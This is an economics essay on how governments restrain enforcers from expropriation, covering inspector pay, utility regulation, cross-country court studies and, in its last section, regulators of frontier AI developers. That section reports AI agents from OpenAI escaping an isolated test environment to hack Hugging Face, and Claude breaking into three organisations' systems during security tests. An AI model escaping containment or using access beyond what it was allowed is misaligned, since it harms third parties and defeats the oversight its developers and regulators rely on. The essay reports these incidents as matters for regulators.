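Jurisdictions may also compete by enforcing less. A town that enforces a safety rule costing a factory 10 a year may lose the factory to a town that ignores the rule. One response is to let towns compete over taxes while a higher government enforces safety everywhere. Firms can then leave a town that taxes them too heavily without escaping the safety rule, though it is much harder for them to leave the higher government's territory.

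Exit offers little protection to an owner whose assets can't move. Spiller and Tommasi report Werner Troesken's argument that American utilities moved from municipal to state regulation in the early 1900s to reduce city regulators' incentives to exploit them. A waterworks could not leave its city, so its owners needed a different regulator.

### High pay, bonds and dismissal

An employer who can dismiss an inspector can discourage misconduct by giving her something to lose. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, or requiring them to post a bond that they lose if they misbehave.

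Suppose an inspector can demand 30 from a mall owner by threatening to invent a violation, and her employer has a one-in-ten chance of finding out and firing her. If she earns an extra 30 a year for as long as she keeps the job, that extra pay is worth 300 to her today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. A one-in-ten chance of losing it is an expected loss of 30, just enough to deter her. The same extra pay would also stop her from neglecting an inspection to save herself 20 of effort, if her employer were as likely to notice. High pay can therefore deter both extortion and neglect.

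The threat of dismissal does little to deter an inspector in her last year, when she has no future pay to lose. A pension or a bond solves this by giving her something to forfeit if she is dismissed. If she deposits 300 when she starts and gets it back on retirement, she has as much to lose on her last day as on her first. At 10 per cent interest the deposit earns her 30 a year, the same as the extra pay, but she has funded it herself. Few inspectors could afford a deposit ten times the size of the payments that might tempt them.

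*Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, 1995) examines how to pay an inspector who monitors a polluting factory and may take a bribe from it. If the fine is 20 and the inspector receives 5 for reporting a violation, any bribe between 5 and 20 leaves both her and the factory better off than an honest report. Paying her the whole fine removes the room for a bribe, but it also gives her 20 for every violation she can invent. Penalties for bribery can remove that room without raising her reward for reporting. If each side expects a bribe to bring a penalty of 8 on average, the inspector wants at least 13 to stay silent, but the factory will pay at most 12, so they can't agree.

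All these schemes depend on the person who judges the inspector. A minister can threaten to dismiss her for inspecting his friend's mall, and the more valuable her job is, the better the threat works. Her employer may also try to expropriate her by finding a pretext to keep her bond. Protection from dismissal makes it easier for her to refuse an illegal order, as Dragu and Polborn's administrators may need to, but it also protects her if she does no work.

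### Utility networks and the price of sunk investment

Owners of telephone, water and electricity companies can't withdraw their investment, because a utility spends most of its money before it has any customers, on pipes or cables that have little value anywhere else. Economists call such spending sunk.

Suppose a network costs 1,000 to build and 50 a year to run, and its parts could be sold for 200. Investors who want a return of 10 per cent will build it if they expect 150 a year from customers, which covers the running costs and leaves them 100. Once they have built it, they will keep it running for anything above 70 a year, because closing it would save them 50 a year and let them invest the 200 elsewhere to earn 20. The regulator can therefore cut the company's revenue by up to 80 a year without losing the service. At a 10 per cent rate of return, an income of 80 a year is worth 800,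 which is the part of the investment that the owners can't recover by selling the parts.

The regulator takes the 800 through its ordinary power to set prices, without seizing any property. Spiller and Tommasi explain that bankruptcy doesn't stop this. Lenders who take over a bankrupt company face the same choice its owners did, and they also keep it running. Lenders who foresee this won't finance the network.

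Sunk costs alone don't make an industry vulnerable to expropriation. Steel mills are hard to use for anything else, but Spiller and Tommasi point out that few voters pay attention to the price of steel. Almost every voter pays for water and electricity, and economies of scale leave few suppliers in each area, so customers readily suspect a monopoly. A price cut wins votes now, but the damage appears only when pipes wear out or a growing suburb needs new ones. If a network can run for ten years without much new investment, a government with an election in three years faces few of the consequences.

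The water company Azurix's account of its dispute with the province of Buenos Aires fits this pattern. Azurix paid almost $440 million for a concession there in 1999. It complained that the province then refused promised price adjustments and failed to invest in waterworks the company needed. Two years later, it decided to return the concession and claim indirect expropriation in international arbitration.

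Companies that fear expropriation protect themselves in ways that hurt customers. They may put off maintenance, invest only where returns are quick, or choose technology that puts less money at risk. Spiller and Tommasi say that private operators in Eastern Europe built mobile telephone networks before fixed ones, partly because mobile networks required much less sunk investment and customers bought their own handsets. Argentina protected investors by raising telephone prices well above international levels before it privatised the companies. The government later broke its promise to index prices, but they had started so high that the companies remained profitable.

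If nobody will invest privately, the state may end up owning the network, and public managers face similar pressure to keep prices low. In a study of water utilities, Savedoff and Spiller (1999) described managers who reduce effort or add staff, consumers too scattered to hold them to account, and governments too short-sighted to raise prices for the sake of later improvements. They called this a low-level equilibrium and identified the government's lack of credibility as the key factor.

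In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, Levy and Spiller (1994) compared telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many regulatory procedures could produce satisfactory results as long as something restrained arbitrary administrative action. Without that restraint, long-term investment did not take place. Countries with unpromising political institutions could still develop credible regulation, but they might need rigid rules, and in some countries public ownership might be the only feasible choice.

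Britain had no constitutional protection against an arbitrary regulator, and a government with a parliamentary majority could change the law. But it put price limits into companies' licences, which the courts treated as contracts. The regulator could change a licence only with the consent of the company or the Competition Commission. Investment rose sharply under this arrangement. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, attributed the commitment to the courts' tradition of upholding contracts, supported by several weak safeguards that reinforced one another.

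Jamaica also used licences, and its history shows that their wording matters. Licences issued under a 1966 law left too much open to restrain the regulator. The licences that followed privatisation in 1988 left it little discretion. Critics complained of a protected monopoly and a high guaranteed return, but Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, defended the arrangement as a second-best response to the country's institutions.

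Galal and Nauriyal (1995), in *Regulation of Telecom in Developing Countries*, attributed Chile's success partly to a detailed law that was hard to change because the legislature was divided among several parties. They contrasted Chile with the Philippines, where the telephone system still suffered from serious underinvestment after more than four decades of private involvement. Their seven countries included four of Levy and Spiller's five, so the two studies are not independent. Chile was also about three times as rich per person as the Philippines before its reforms, and had used competition and benchmark prices to solve other problems. Limits on discretion plausibly encouraged investment, but these cases can't show how much of the difference the limits explain.

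Rigid limits also protect companies from changes that would benefit the public. Cable & Wireless held a monopoly over Jamaican telecommunications under its 1988 licence, and the government had to negotiate with the company to end that monopoly. They reached an agreement in 1999, and the first mobile competitor entered in 2001. Within two years the island had four mobile operators. A company that can veto price cuts may also be able to veto new duties, so a licence that relaxes the non-expropriation constraint can leave a regulator unable to correct bad conduct that nobody foresaw when the licence was signed.

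### Whoever creates a limit can remove it

All of these arrangements face an old objection. Dragu and Polborn trace it to Jean Bodin, Thomas Hobbes and John Austin, who thought it incoherent to say that law limits a government, because the government would have to bind itself. For example, a parliament that caps fines can later raise the cap.

Governments can make a promise not to expropriate more credible by giving regulation to an independent agency. Only a few such agencies existed in Europe in the early 1980s, and Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, found that governments set them up widely over the next two decades, partly to reassure investors in privatised utilities. But Spiller and Tommasi note that where one party controls both the executive and parliament, a single act can change an agency's powers or abolish it. Britain merged its electricity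 and gas regulators over the electricity regulator's objections. An independent agency may also bankrupt a company that ministers would have spared.

The best reply to the objection that governments can remove limits is that they may lose by doing so. If a ruler needs a year to repeal a limit on taxes, the builder can stop working before the repeal takes effect, so the ruler gains nothing. Delay protects the owner of a network much less. Two years' warning reduces the value of seizing the 800 only to about 660, because the owner can stop expanding but can't dig up the pipes and recover the money.

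Such owners may do better if removing the limit would hurt the government's own supporters. Spiller (1992), in *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization*, recommended selling shares widely to the public and allowing several companies into the market, so that more people would lose from an attack on the industry. In the network example, cutting prices moves 80 a year from shareholders to customers. If the customers own 40 per cent of the shares, they lose 32 as shareholders, so the cut is worth only 48 to them. This protection also costs the government money, because outside investors hold a smaller stake and pay less for the company.

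Spiller and Tommasi mention bilateral investment treaties, which can make it expensive for a government to break a contract with a foreign company, even if voters want it broken. A government has more reason to pay a tribunal's award if it expects to need foreign capital again.

A ruling elite may also be able to change its own incentives, so that its power needs no limit. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, modelled an elite that can either take outsiders' resources and share them among its members, or use them for a public good that benefits everyone. Suppose there are 100 people, and each unit spent on the public good gives everyone a benefit of 0.05. An elite of 10 prefers to steal, because each member gets a tenth of every unit taken. Outsiders foresee this and don't invest. If the elite admits ten more people, each member's share falls to a twentieth, the same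 as the benefit from the public good. Langtry assumes that the elite then chooses the public good, so outsiders invest.

But Langtry also assumes that the elite can never take property rights back. Without that assumption, the original ten could admit ten more, wait for outsiders to invest, then expel the newcomers and steal everything. The admission is credible only if the newcomers gain enough power to resist expulsion. Myerson's captains solve the same problem by meeting at court.

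A limit that is hard to remove is also hard to improve. In Spiller and Tommasi's theory, rigid rules make sense when political disagreement over an issue is large compared with changes in economic and technological conditions. Early utility regulation fitted that description because disputes over who should pay mattered more than new technology. Where conditions change faster than politicians' aims, a government that binds itself may lose more from outdated rules than it gains from investors' trust.

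| Arrangement | How it restrains the enforcer | Constraint it relaxes | Effect on the other constraint | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long horizon and a stake in output | Taking too much now reduces later income | Both, if the horizon is long | A stake in a violator's output makes closing it more expensive | Office is short, or the ruler values power over revenue |
| Fine ceilings and compensation | There is less to gain from taking | Non-expropriation | Tightens enforcement when fines or taxes do part of the punishing | The enforcer takes in other ways, such as by cutting prices |
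| Courts and administrators who can refuse | Taking requires other people's help | Non-expropriation | Appeals and cautious officials can make punishment more expensive | Supporters share the proceeds, or officials expect one another to obey |
| Exit and competing jurisdictions | People and assets move out of reach | Non-expropriation | Tightens enforcement, because violators also leave | Assets can't move |
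| High pay, bonds and dismissal | Misconduct puts a valuable job or deposit at risk | Both, if the employer can detect both failures | Commissions on fines help enforcement but reward false accusations | The employer is corrupt or keeps the bond |
| Detailed licences | Changes need the company's consent | Non-expropriation | Tightens enforcement if the company can block new duties | Courts don't uphold the licence, or its terms leave too much open |

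## Evidence from courts, constrained governments and investment

Levy and Spiller's telecommunications cases suggest that investors stay away when nothing restrains a government, but five countries are too few to tell whether restraint matters more than good courts. Acemoglu and Johnson (2005), in *Unbundling Institutions*, compared the two across several dozen former European colonies. Colonies with tighter limits on their rulers had become much richer, but better contract enforcement was not associated with greater wealth after controlling for those limits. Aldashev and Zanarone sought to explain this puzzling result and tested their explanation on much of the same data.

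### Why better courts seemed not to matter

Acemoglu and Johnson distinguished institutions that protect citizens from the government and powerful elites from institutions that support contracts between ordinary citizens. They considered calling the two kinds "vertical" and "horizontal", the names Aldashev and Zanarone later gave to their two constraints.

Acemoglu and Johnson's main measure of contract enforcement came from a survey of lawyers in 109 countries about how to collect on a bounced cheque. It scores the formalities a court requires, such as written arguments and professional judges, so a higher score means worse enforcement. Two other measures were based on collecting a larger commercial debt. For protection against expropriation, they mainly used a score from 1 to 7 for the constraints on a country's executive, averaged over the 1990s.

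A simple comparison of countries can't show whether better courts make a country richer, because rich countries can also afford better courts. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore used instruments, which are factors that affect an institution but should affect income only through it. Their instrument for contract enforcement was whether Britain had ruled the colony, since Britain imposed its common law, which requires fewer formalities. For executive constraints they used either the death rate among European settlers or local population density in 1500. Where many settlers died, or colonisers found many people to force into labour, Europeans tended to set up governments that could take what they liked. Elsewhere they tended to settle in large numbers and put limits on government.

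In the main estimate, which covers 51 countries, one more point of executive constraint raised the logarithm of income per head by 0.99, making income about 2.7 times as high. The standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, was 0.29, and researchers usually want an estimate to be at least twice its standard error. One more point of legal formalism changed the logarithm by only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.24. When Acemoglu and Johnson used population density instead of settler deaths, they could include 60 countries, and the estimates were 0.88 for executive constraint and almost exactly zero for legal formalism.

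Investment followed the same pattern. Each additional point of constraint on the executive raised investment by 4.7 per cent of GDP, a large increase for countries that invested about 12 per cent on average. Legal formalities had a clear effect only on the size of the stock market.

Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is that people can work around bad courts. A lender who can't easily sue may charge more interest or lend only to people he knows, which is a form of private ordering. They cite a World Bank study which found that creditors in Malawi, Moldova and Mozambique wrote contracts that let them seize collateral without the standard court procedure. But a contract can't stop the state from expropriating, because the state itself enforces contracts.

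Surveys of firms support the claim that the two kinds of institution are distinct. Firms' complaints about courts varied with a country's legal origin but not with settler deaths, while the opposite was true of their complaints about official corruption. The finding that courts don't affect income is less certain. The estimate has a standard error of 0.24, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall in income of about a third to a rise of about two-thirds for each extra point of legal formalism.

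### Whether courts help only under a restrained ruler

Aldashev and Zanarone thought the effect of courts might differ between countries in a way the average doesn't show. In their 2014 model, better courts help only if the enforcement constraint binds. To look for this in the data, they added an interaction term, the executive-constraint score multiplied by the measure of courts, which shows whether the effect of courts changes as constraints on the executive tighten.

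Aldashev and Zanarone assessed courts using the World Bank's index of how complicated it is to recover a commercial debt, which runs from about 3 to 9 in their sample. Their two outcomes were income per head in 2003 and a country's attractiveness to foreign investors, who risk a whole plant when they build one abroad. They considered the second outcome closer to the productive effort in their model.

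To measure attractiveness, they used a gravity equation, which predicts how much each country invests in each other country:

log(1 + investment from i in j) = investor effect + recipient effect + effects of distance, language and colonial ties

They estimated this on data for 1991 to 2005, with separate investor and recipient effects for each year, and used each country's average recipient effect as the measure of its attractiveness. Without this correction, a country next to a large economy would look attractive just because of its location.

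When they left out the interaction term, they found the same pattern as Acemoglu and Johnson. Executive constraints raised both outcomes, and complicated procedures had no significant effect. With the interaction term, the effect of procedures did vary with constraints. Their instruments were British legal origin, population density in 1500 and the product of the two. For income per head, one more point of procedural complexity changed the logarithm by

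3.896 − 0.787 × executive constraint

Simpler procedures raise income when the constraint score is above about 5 and reduce it when the score is lower. The table gives the results for both outcomes. Aldashev and Zanarone don't report the turning points in the last column, which are calculated from the coefficients.

| Outcome | Controls for religion and access to the sea | Countries | Interaction term (standard error) | Constraint score above which better courts help |
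|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness to foreign investors | No | 66 | −0.809 (0.433) | 5.2 |
| Income per head | No | 68 | −0.787 (0.380) | 5.0 |
| Attractiveness to foreign investors | Yes | 66 | −0.929 (0.418) | 4.4 |
| Income per head | Yes | 68 | −0.756 (0.419) | 3.1 |

All four estimates have the sign the model predicts, but each is only about twice its standard error. The turning point is much less certain than the sign. The average constraint score in the sample is 4.3, so a typical country would lose income from better courts according to the second row but gain according to the fourth. A reformer couldn't use these estimates to decide which countries should improve their courts first.

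The size of the effects is also hard to believe. Taken literally, the second row means that one more point of procedural complexity would make the country with the least constrained ruler 22 times as rich and cut income by 80 per cent in the country with the most constrained ruler. The regression without instruments gives a rise of 35 per cent in the first country and a fall of 22 per cent in the second. Those figures are more plausible, but they may partly reflect the effect of income on institutions.

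Aldashev and Zanarone don't discuss it, but the same coefficients imply that tighter constraints on the executive raise income only where procedural complexity is below about 6.2. The average is 5.9, so limiting the ruler would make people poorer in a large part of the sample. The model allows for some harm of this kind, because a ruler who can't raise a cheat's taxes has to use more expensive punishments. But the result is strange given Acemoglu and Johnson's finding that such limits matter more than anything else they measured.

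In the 2017 article, harm under unconstrained rulers became a headline result. But the article describes the pattern in terms of faster courts in developing countries, whereas the 2014 draft measured complicated procedures in former colonies. The two results agree in direction but estimate different quantities, since a court that requires many steps may still complete them quickly.

### How much the colonial instruments can show

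Acemoglu and Johnson had already looked for an interaction between the two kinds of institution and mention in a footnote that they found no significant one. Their main measures were legal formalism and settler deaths, whereas Aldashev and Zanarone used procedural complexity and population density, which gave them 69 countries instead of 51. Aldashev and Zanarone acknowledge that their results point the same way but are less significant when they use settler deaths as the instrument. The smaller sample may explain this, but the interaction may also depend on which reasonable measure a researcher picks.

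Population density is a weak instrument for executive constraints. In Acemoglu and Johnson's data, density and British rule together explain only 15 per cent of the variation in constraints. When an instrument explains so little, a small flaw in it can greatly distort the result. Such distortion may be why the effects in the interaction regressions are so large.

This evidence may be flawed, because Europeans who settled in thinly populated places brought schooling, tools and trading contacts as well as limits on government, and any of these could have made their descendants richer. Acemoglu and Johnson give a reasonable reply to a related objection about disease. They point out that malaria and yellow fever killed Europeans but had much less effect on local adults, many of whom had some immunity, so these diseases are unlikely to explain why the same places are poor today. But this reply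 doesn't address the effects of the settlers' schooling, tools and trading contacts.

British rule may also have affected income in ways other than how courts handled debts. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this but argue that it would make courts look more important than they are, so their low estimate is, if anything, too high. Aldashev and Zanarone can't use the same defence because they claim that the effect of courts changes direction, and a bias that differs between types of colony could produce that change by itself.

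The interaction term depends on comparing British colonies with other colonies, in both thinly and densely populated places. The thinly populated British colonies include the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If these four are rich for some reason unrelated to their courts, the estimate may reflect that reason rather than the effect of combining simple procedures with constrained government. Rerunning the regression without them would be an easy check, but the 2014 draft doesn't report it.

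### Newer evidence on court speed

Researchers can avoid relying on colonial history by following the same countries over time. *Timely Justice as a Determinant of Economic Growth* (Djankov, Melcarne and colleagues, 2024) does this for 169 countries between 2004 and 2019, using lawyers' reports of how long a court takes to resolve a typical breach-of-contract case. In the paper's basic estimate, an extra 100 days was associated with annual growth about 1.2 percentage points lower.

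Other methods give very different estimates. One that takes more account of past growth produced an effect almost ten times as large. Another, which also allows growth to affect the courts, gave a figure as low as 0.06 percentage points for the same 100 days. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is too uncertain to base a court reform on any one estimate.

Djankov and colleagues divided countries by growth, income, public-sector capacity and legal tradition, but not by constraints on the executive, so they didn't test whether the effect of faster courts depends on those constraints. Faster courts could help on average and still do harm in some countries. If they added 2 percentage points to growth in 60 per cent of countries and took away 1 point in the rest, average growth would still rise by 0.8 points.

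One of their comparisons counts mildly against the 2017 result. Slow courts hurt low- and middle-income countries more than rich ones. Poorer countries tend to have less constrained rulers, so if faster courts did harm under such rulers, we would expect speed to help those countries less. But income is only a loose guide to constraint, since many poor countries have held their governments in check and some rich ones have not.

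They also found that delay reduced growth in civil-law countries but had no detectable effect in common-law ones. Court speed doesn't explain the difference, since common-law courts took 649 days on average and civil-law courts took 640. British legal origin therefore predicts simpler procedures but, at least across this larger group, not faster ones. Anyone who wants to use it as an instrument for court speed would first have to show that it predicts speed among former colonies.

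Studies of a single country can isolate the effect of courts more cleanly. *The Real Effects of Judicial Enforcement* (Pezone 2017) uses a reorganisation of Italian court districts that changed how long trials took. Making trials 10 per cent longer reduced firms' employment by between 2.4 and 2.9 per cent, and heavily indebted firms suffered more. Italy has independent courts and an elected government that answers to parliament, so it is the kind of country where Aldashev and Zanarone would expect better courts to help. Testing the other half of their claim would require a similar reorganisation under a ruler with few limits on his power.

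Aldashev and Zanarone suggest China as an example of reform in such a country. After the Cultural Revolution, reformers first made property more secure and left the courts underdeveloped. Aldashev and Zanarone cite legal scholars and economists who say that better courts became urgent for further growth only later. In the model, this order is best when expropriation is the main fear. But China's reformers changed many other things over the same decades, and Aldashev and Zanarone leave a proper study of the case for later work.

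### What the data leave out

None of these studies observes an enforcer deciding whether to punish or expropriate. The World Bank's index measures how difficult a debt case is, but not whether the government will act against a debtor who ignores the judgment, so it is closer to a measure of detection probability than of shirking. The constraint score describes the rules that bind the executive. Acemoglu and Johnson preferred it to ratings of expropriation risk because those ratings depend partly on whether governments have taken anything, and a government may have taken nothing because people had already stopped investing.

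Income and foreign investment are even less direct evidence of what the enforcer chooses. Investment may be low because firms fear the ruler, because they can't rely on their suppliers or because the country has a small market. Conditions inside firms might be more informative. Aldashev and colleagues later found that private firms give plant managers less say over hiring, investment, products and prices in countries where property is less secure. The link remained after they allowed for differences in trust, but it is only a correlation.

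The model in that later work also raises a problem for the earlier regressions. It predicts that strengthening political institutions a little can reduce output, while strengthening them a lot increases it. The interaction term lets the benefit of tighter constraints vary with the quality of courts, but not with how tight the constraints already are, so the regressions would average the fall and the rise together.

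Most importantly, the regressions include no measure of the cost of punishment, although Aldashev and Zanarone's trade-off depends on it. Their test compares countries with different courts and different limits on the ruler, so it concerns the detection probability and the expropriable share. A country where the cost of punishment had fallen would look the same in these data as one where it had not. Aldashev and Zanarone use historical evidence to examine changes in this cost.

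### Cheaper coercion and the Law Merchant

State courts gradually took over from the Law Merchant, which punished cheating traders with boycotts. Aldashev and Zanarone observe that rulers became better at coercion over the same centuries, helped by technologies from the stirrup to firearms. Their model predicts that merchants will turn to the state as coercion becomes easier. They argue that this prediction is easier to test than others, because historians can measure a general improvement in coercion more easily than its separate effects on punishment and taxation. But they don't test it. They show only that two trends moved in the expected directions, during a period when many other things changed in Europe.

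Better weapons may also be a poor measure of how easily a ruler can punish people. Cavalry can win a battle, but a ruler who wants to punish a merchant for not paying his builder needs officers to find the merchant and a prison to hold him. Firearms could have made it much easier for rulers to tax a city without making it any easier to jail a debtor.

In 2011, Masten and Prüfer proposed another reason for the change. As trade spread from local markets to distant ones, merchants found it harder to learn who had cheated, and a boycott works only if other traders hear about the offence. Aldashev and Zanarone think this explanation complements theirs, but it could account for the change even if coercion had not improved.

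In the earlier example of patient parties, future cooperation was worth 10 and the builder's pay was 8, so private ordering worked as long as the ruler's power was no higher than 0.25. Suppose that, because of distance, other traders hear of only four breaches in five. The future trade needed to keep the merchant honest then rises from 8 to 10, the full value of future cooperation, so private ordering works only if the ruler can seize nothing. A ruler with a power of 0.25 would still be willing to punish, so the merchants would move to his courts even though his power hadn't changed.

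Distance can also make a judge's work harder. If the ruler heard of only half of all breaches, instead of the 60 per cent in that example, he would no longer be willing to punish, and the merchants would have no working system. Masten and Prüfer's explanation therefore holds only if distance damaged boycotts more than courts. Historians could tell the two explanations apart by finding places where trade distances grew while rulers stayed weak, or where rulers grew stronger while trade stayed local.

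Both explanations assume that merchants once managed without a ruler's force, but historians disagree about how private the Law Merchant was. If judges at a fair could call on the local lord's officers to seize a cheat's goods, merchants already had a small state to enforce their judgments. The later change would then have been from many weak enforcers to a few strong ones. Enforcers would still have gained power, but not through the move from private ordering to the state that the model describes.

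## Regulators of frontier AI: powers to enforce and powers to take

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build today's most capable AI systems, and a few public bodies have the power to punish them. Aldashev and Zanarone's two constraints apply to those bodies as they do to a ruler. Officials must be willing to punish developers that break the rules and unwilling to take from those that comply.

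### How the model fits AI companies

Most people can't inspect an AI model, so they rely on officials to do it under laws their representatives pass. The public also depends on developers to keep promises that they are tempted to break. A developer can break its promises by releasing a model without assessing the risks, guarding it poorly or hiding an accident. Developers also own things that an enforcer might want.

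A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model, may be the easiest asset for a government to take. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) notes that people can copy weight files in seconds and send them anywhere. If a government obtained a copy, the company would still have its own but would no longer control who used the model. Computing capacity is different, because a company cannot move a data centre out of the country. A government might also demand a share of the company's revenue, a share of the company itself, or a say over what customers may do with its models.

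Models go out of date quickly, which gives a government some reason not to seize one. Suppose that free use of a current model is worth 100 to a government before a better one replaces it, and that ordinary dealings with its developer are worth 20 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, those dealings are worth 200 in total, so a government that expects a seizure to end them does better to leave the model alone. But if rivals offer models that are nearly as good, the government might lose only 4 a year without this developer, or 40 in total, and would gain by seizing the model.

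The model fits less well in two respects, because Aldashev and Zanarone's ruler never hires the builder, whereas governments buy AI systems and use them in war. First, a government can put great pressure on a developer without expropriating it, since a customer who refuses to buy on the seller's terms takes nothing from the seller. Second, a government may want a dangerous capability for its own use while being responsible for restricting it.

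The ruler also holds all the coercive power himself, whereas in AI several bodies each hold part of it. The European Commission can fine a developer but has no army. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, buys AI for the military but doesn't enforce AI safety law. The US Department of Commerce decides which chips a company may export. These bodies differ in their reasons to punish companies, their reach over companies' assets and their stake in future dealings with them.

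### What the enforcers could do by December 2026

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

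The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, within a month of gaining its new powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. The office must warn in each request that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model.

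Two incidents gave the EU's AI Office something more serious to investigate. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, Anthropic's testing partner had given Claude real internet access by mistake. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office wrote to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

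By early December the Commission had not fined either company. KultureGeek reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that unnamed people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

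The hacks were well known, but that didn't give the Commission a violation it could punish. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents at all. The Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market, and both companies were running tests. But KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, and to report serious incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the hacks could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In the model, a gap in the law lowers the detection probability q as much as a missing witness does.

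Punishing a developer may bring American retaliation as well as legal costs. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expected an investigation to increase those tensions. Suppose the Commission sees a one-in-four chance that a fine would lead to American tariffs costing Europe $10 billion. The expected cost would be $2.5 billion, about twice the largest fine it could impose on a developer with turnover of $40 billion. A regulator could therefore fail the enforcement constraint even with ample legal powers.

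American states have passed narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has assigned oversight to its Department of Financial Services, which Maria Vullo headed during the Lloyd's dispute.

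Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with oversight of the people who check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced, proposed to let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct.

Federal policy relies on developers' consent. Koonin describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may share models with federal evaluators. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval before release, and the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. The Associated Press reported that he and six technology companies signed a White House accord in September on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for breaking it. Enforcement is left to customers, investors and other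 companies, who first have to find out that a developer has broken its commitments.

### What a capped fine can deter

For a developer with turnover of $40 billion, the maximum European fine of 3 per cent of turnover is $1.2 billion. If the Commission has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the expected fine is at most $0.6 billion.

| Rule | Largest fine at turnover of $40 billion | Expected fine at a 50% chance of detection |
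|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, each violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| White House accord | None | None |

A violation can easily earn a developer more than the expected fine of $0.6 billion. A developer with annual sales of $40 billion takes in about $3.3 billion a month. If skipping a safety evaluation lets it release a model a month early, the extra profit exceeds the expected fine once it passes about 18 per cent of a normal month's sales. Perfect detection would double the expected fine to $1.2 billion, but a violation worth $2 billion would still be profitable. The state penalties are much smaller, and a company of this size takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

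Even the European figure is a high estimate. The Commission calculates the ceiling from turnover in the previous financial year, so a developer that has just doubled its sales from $20 billion to $40 billion faces a maximum fine of $0.6 billion and an expected fine of $0.3 billion. The Act also requires the Commission to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, so it might impose less than the maximum.

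Besides avoiding fines, a developer has reason to obey because an incident could drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. The Commission can also impose a heavier penalty by keeping the developer's models off the European market. If a quarter of the developer's sales are in Europe, a two-month ban would cost it about $1.7 billion in revenue. But European businesses that use the models would lose them too, which makes the Commission more reluctant to act. The Commission could also use this power against a careful developer, just as an inspector who can close malls could close a safe one.

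The cap on fines weakens deterrence, but it also limits what the Commission could take from a developer that has done nothing wrong. Fines go to the EU's general budget, so AI Office officials can't keep them. Companies can also challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. European officials have so far had few opportunities to expropriate a developer under this law. The most serious accusation of expropriation has come from the United States and concerns a law on military purchasing.

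### What the Department of War demanded of Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out mostly undisputed facts. The Department of War began using versions of Claude built for national security work in March 2025, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used Claude.

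In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

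Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with it or any other agency. Alternatively, he said, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence.

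Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also announced that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

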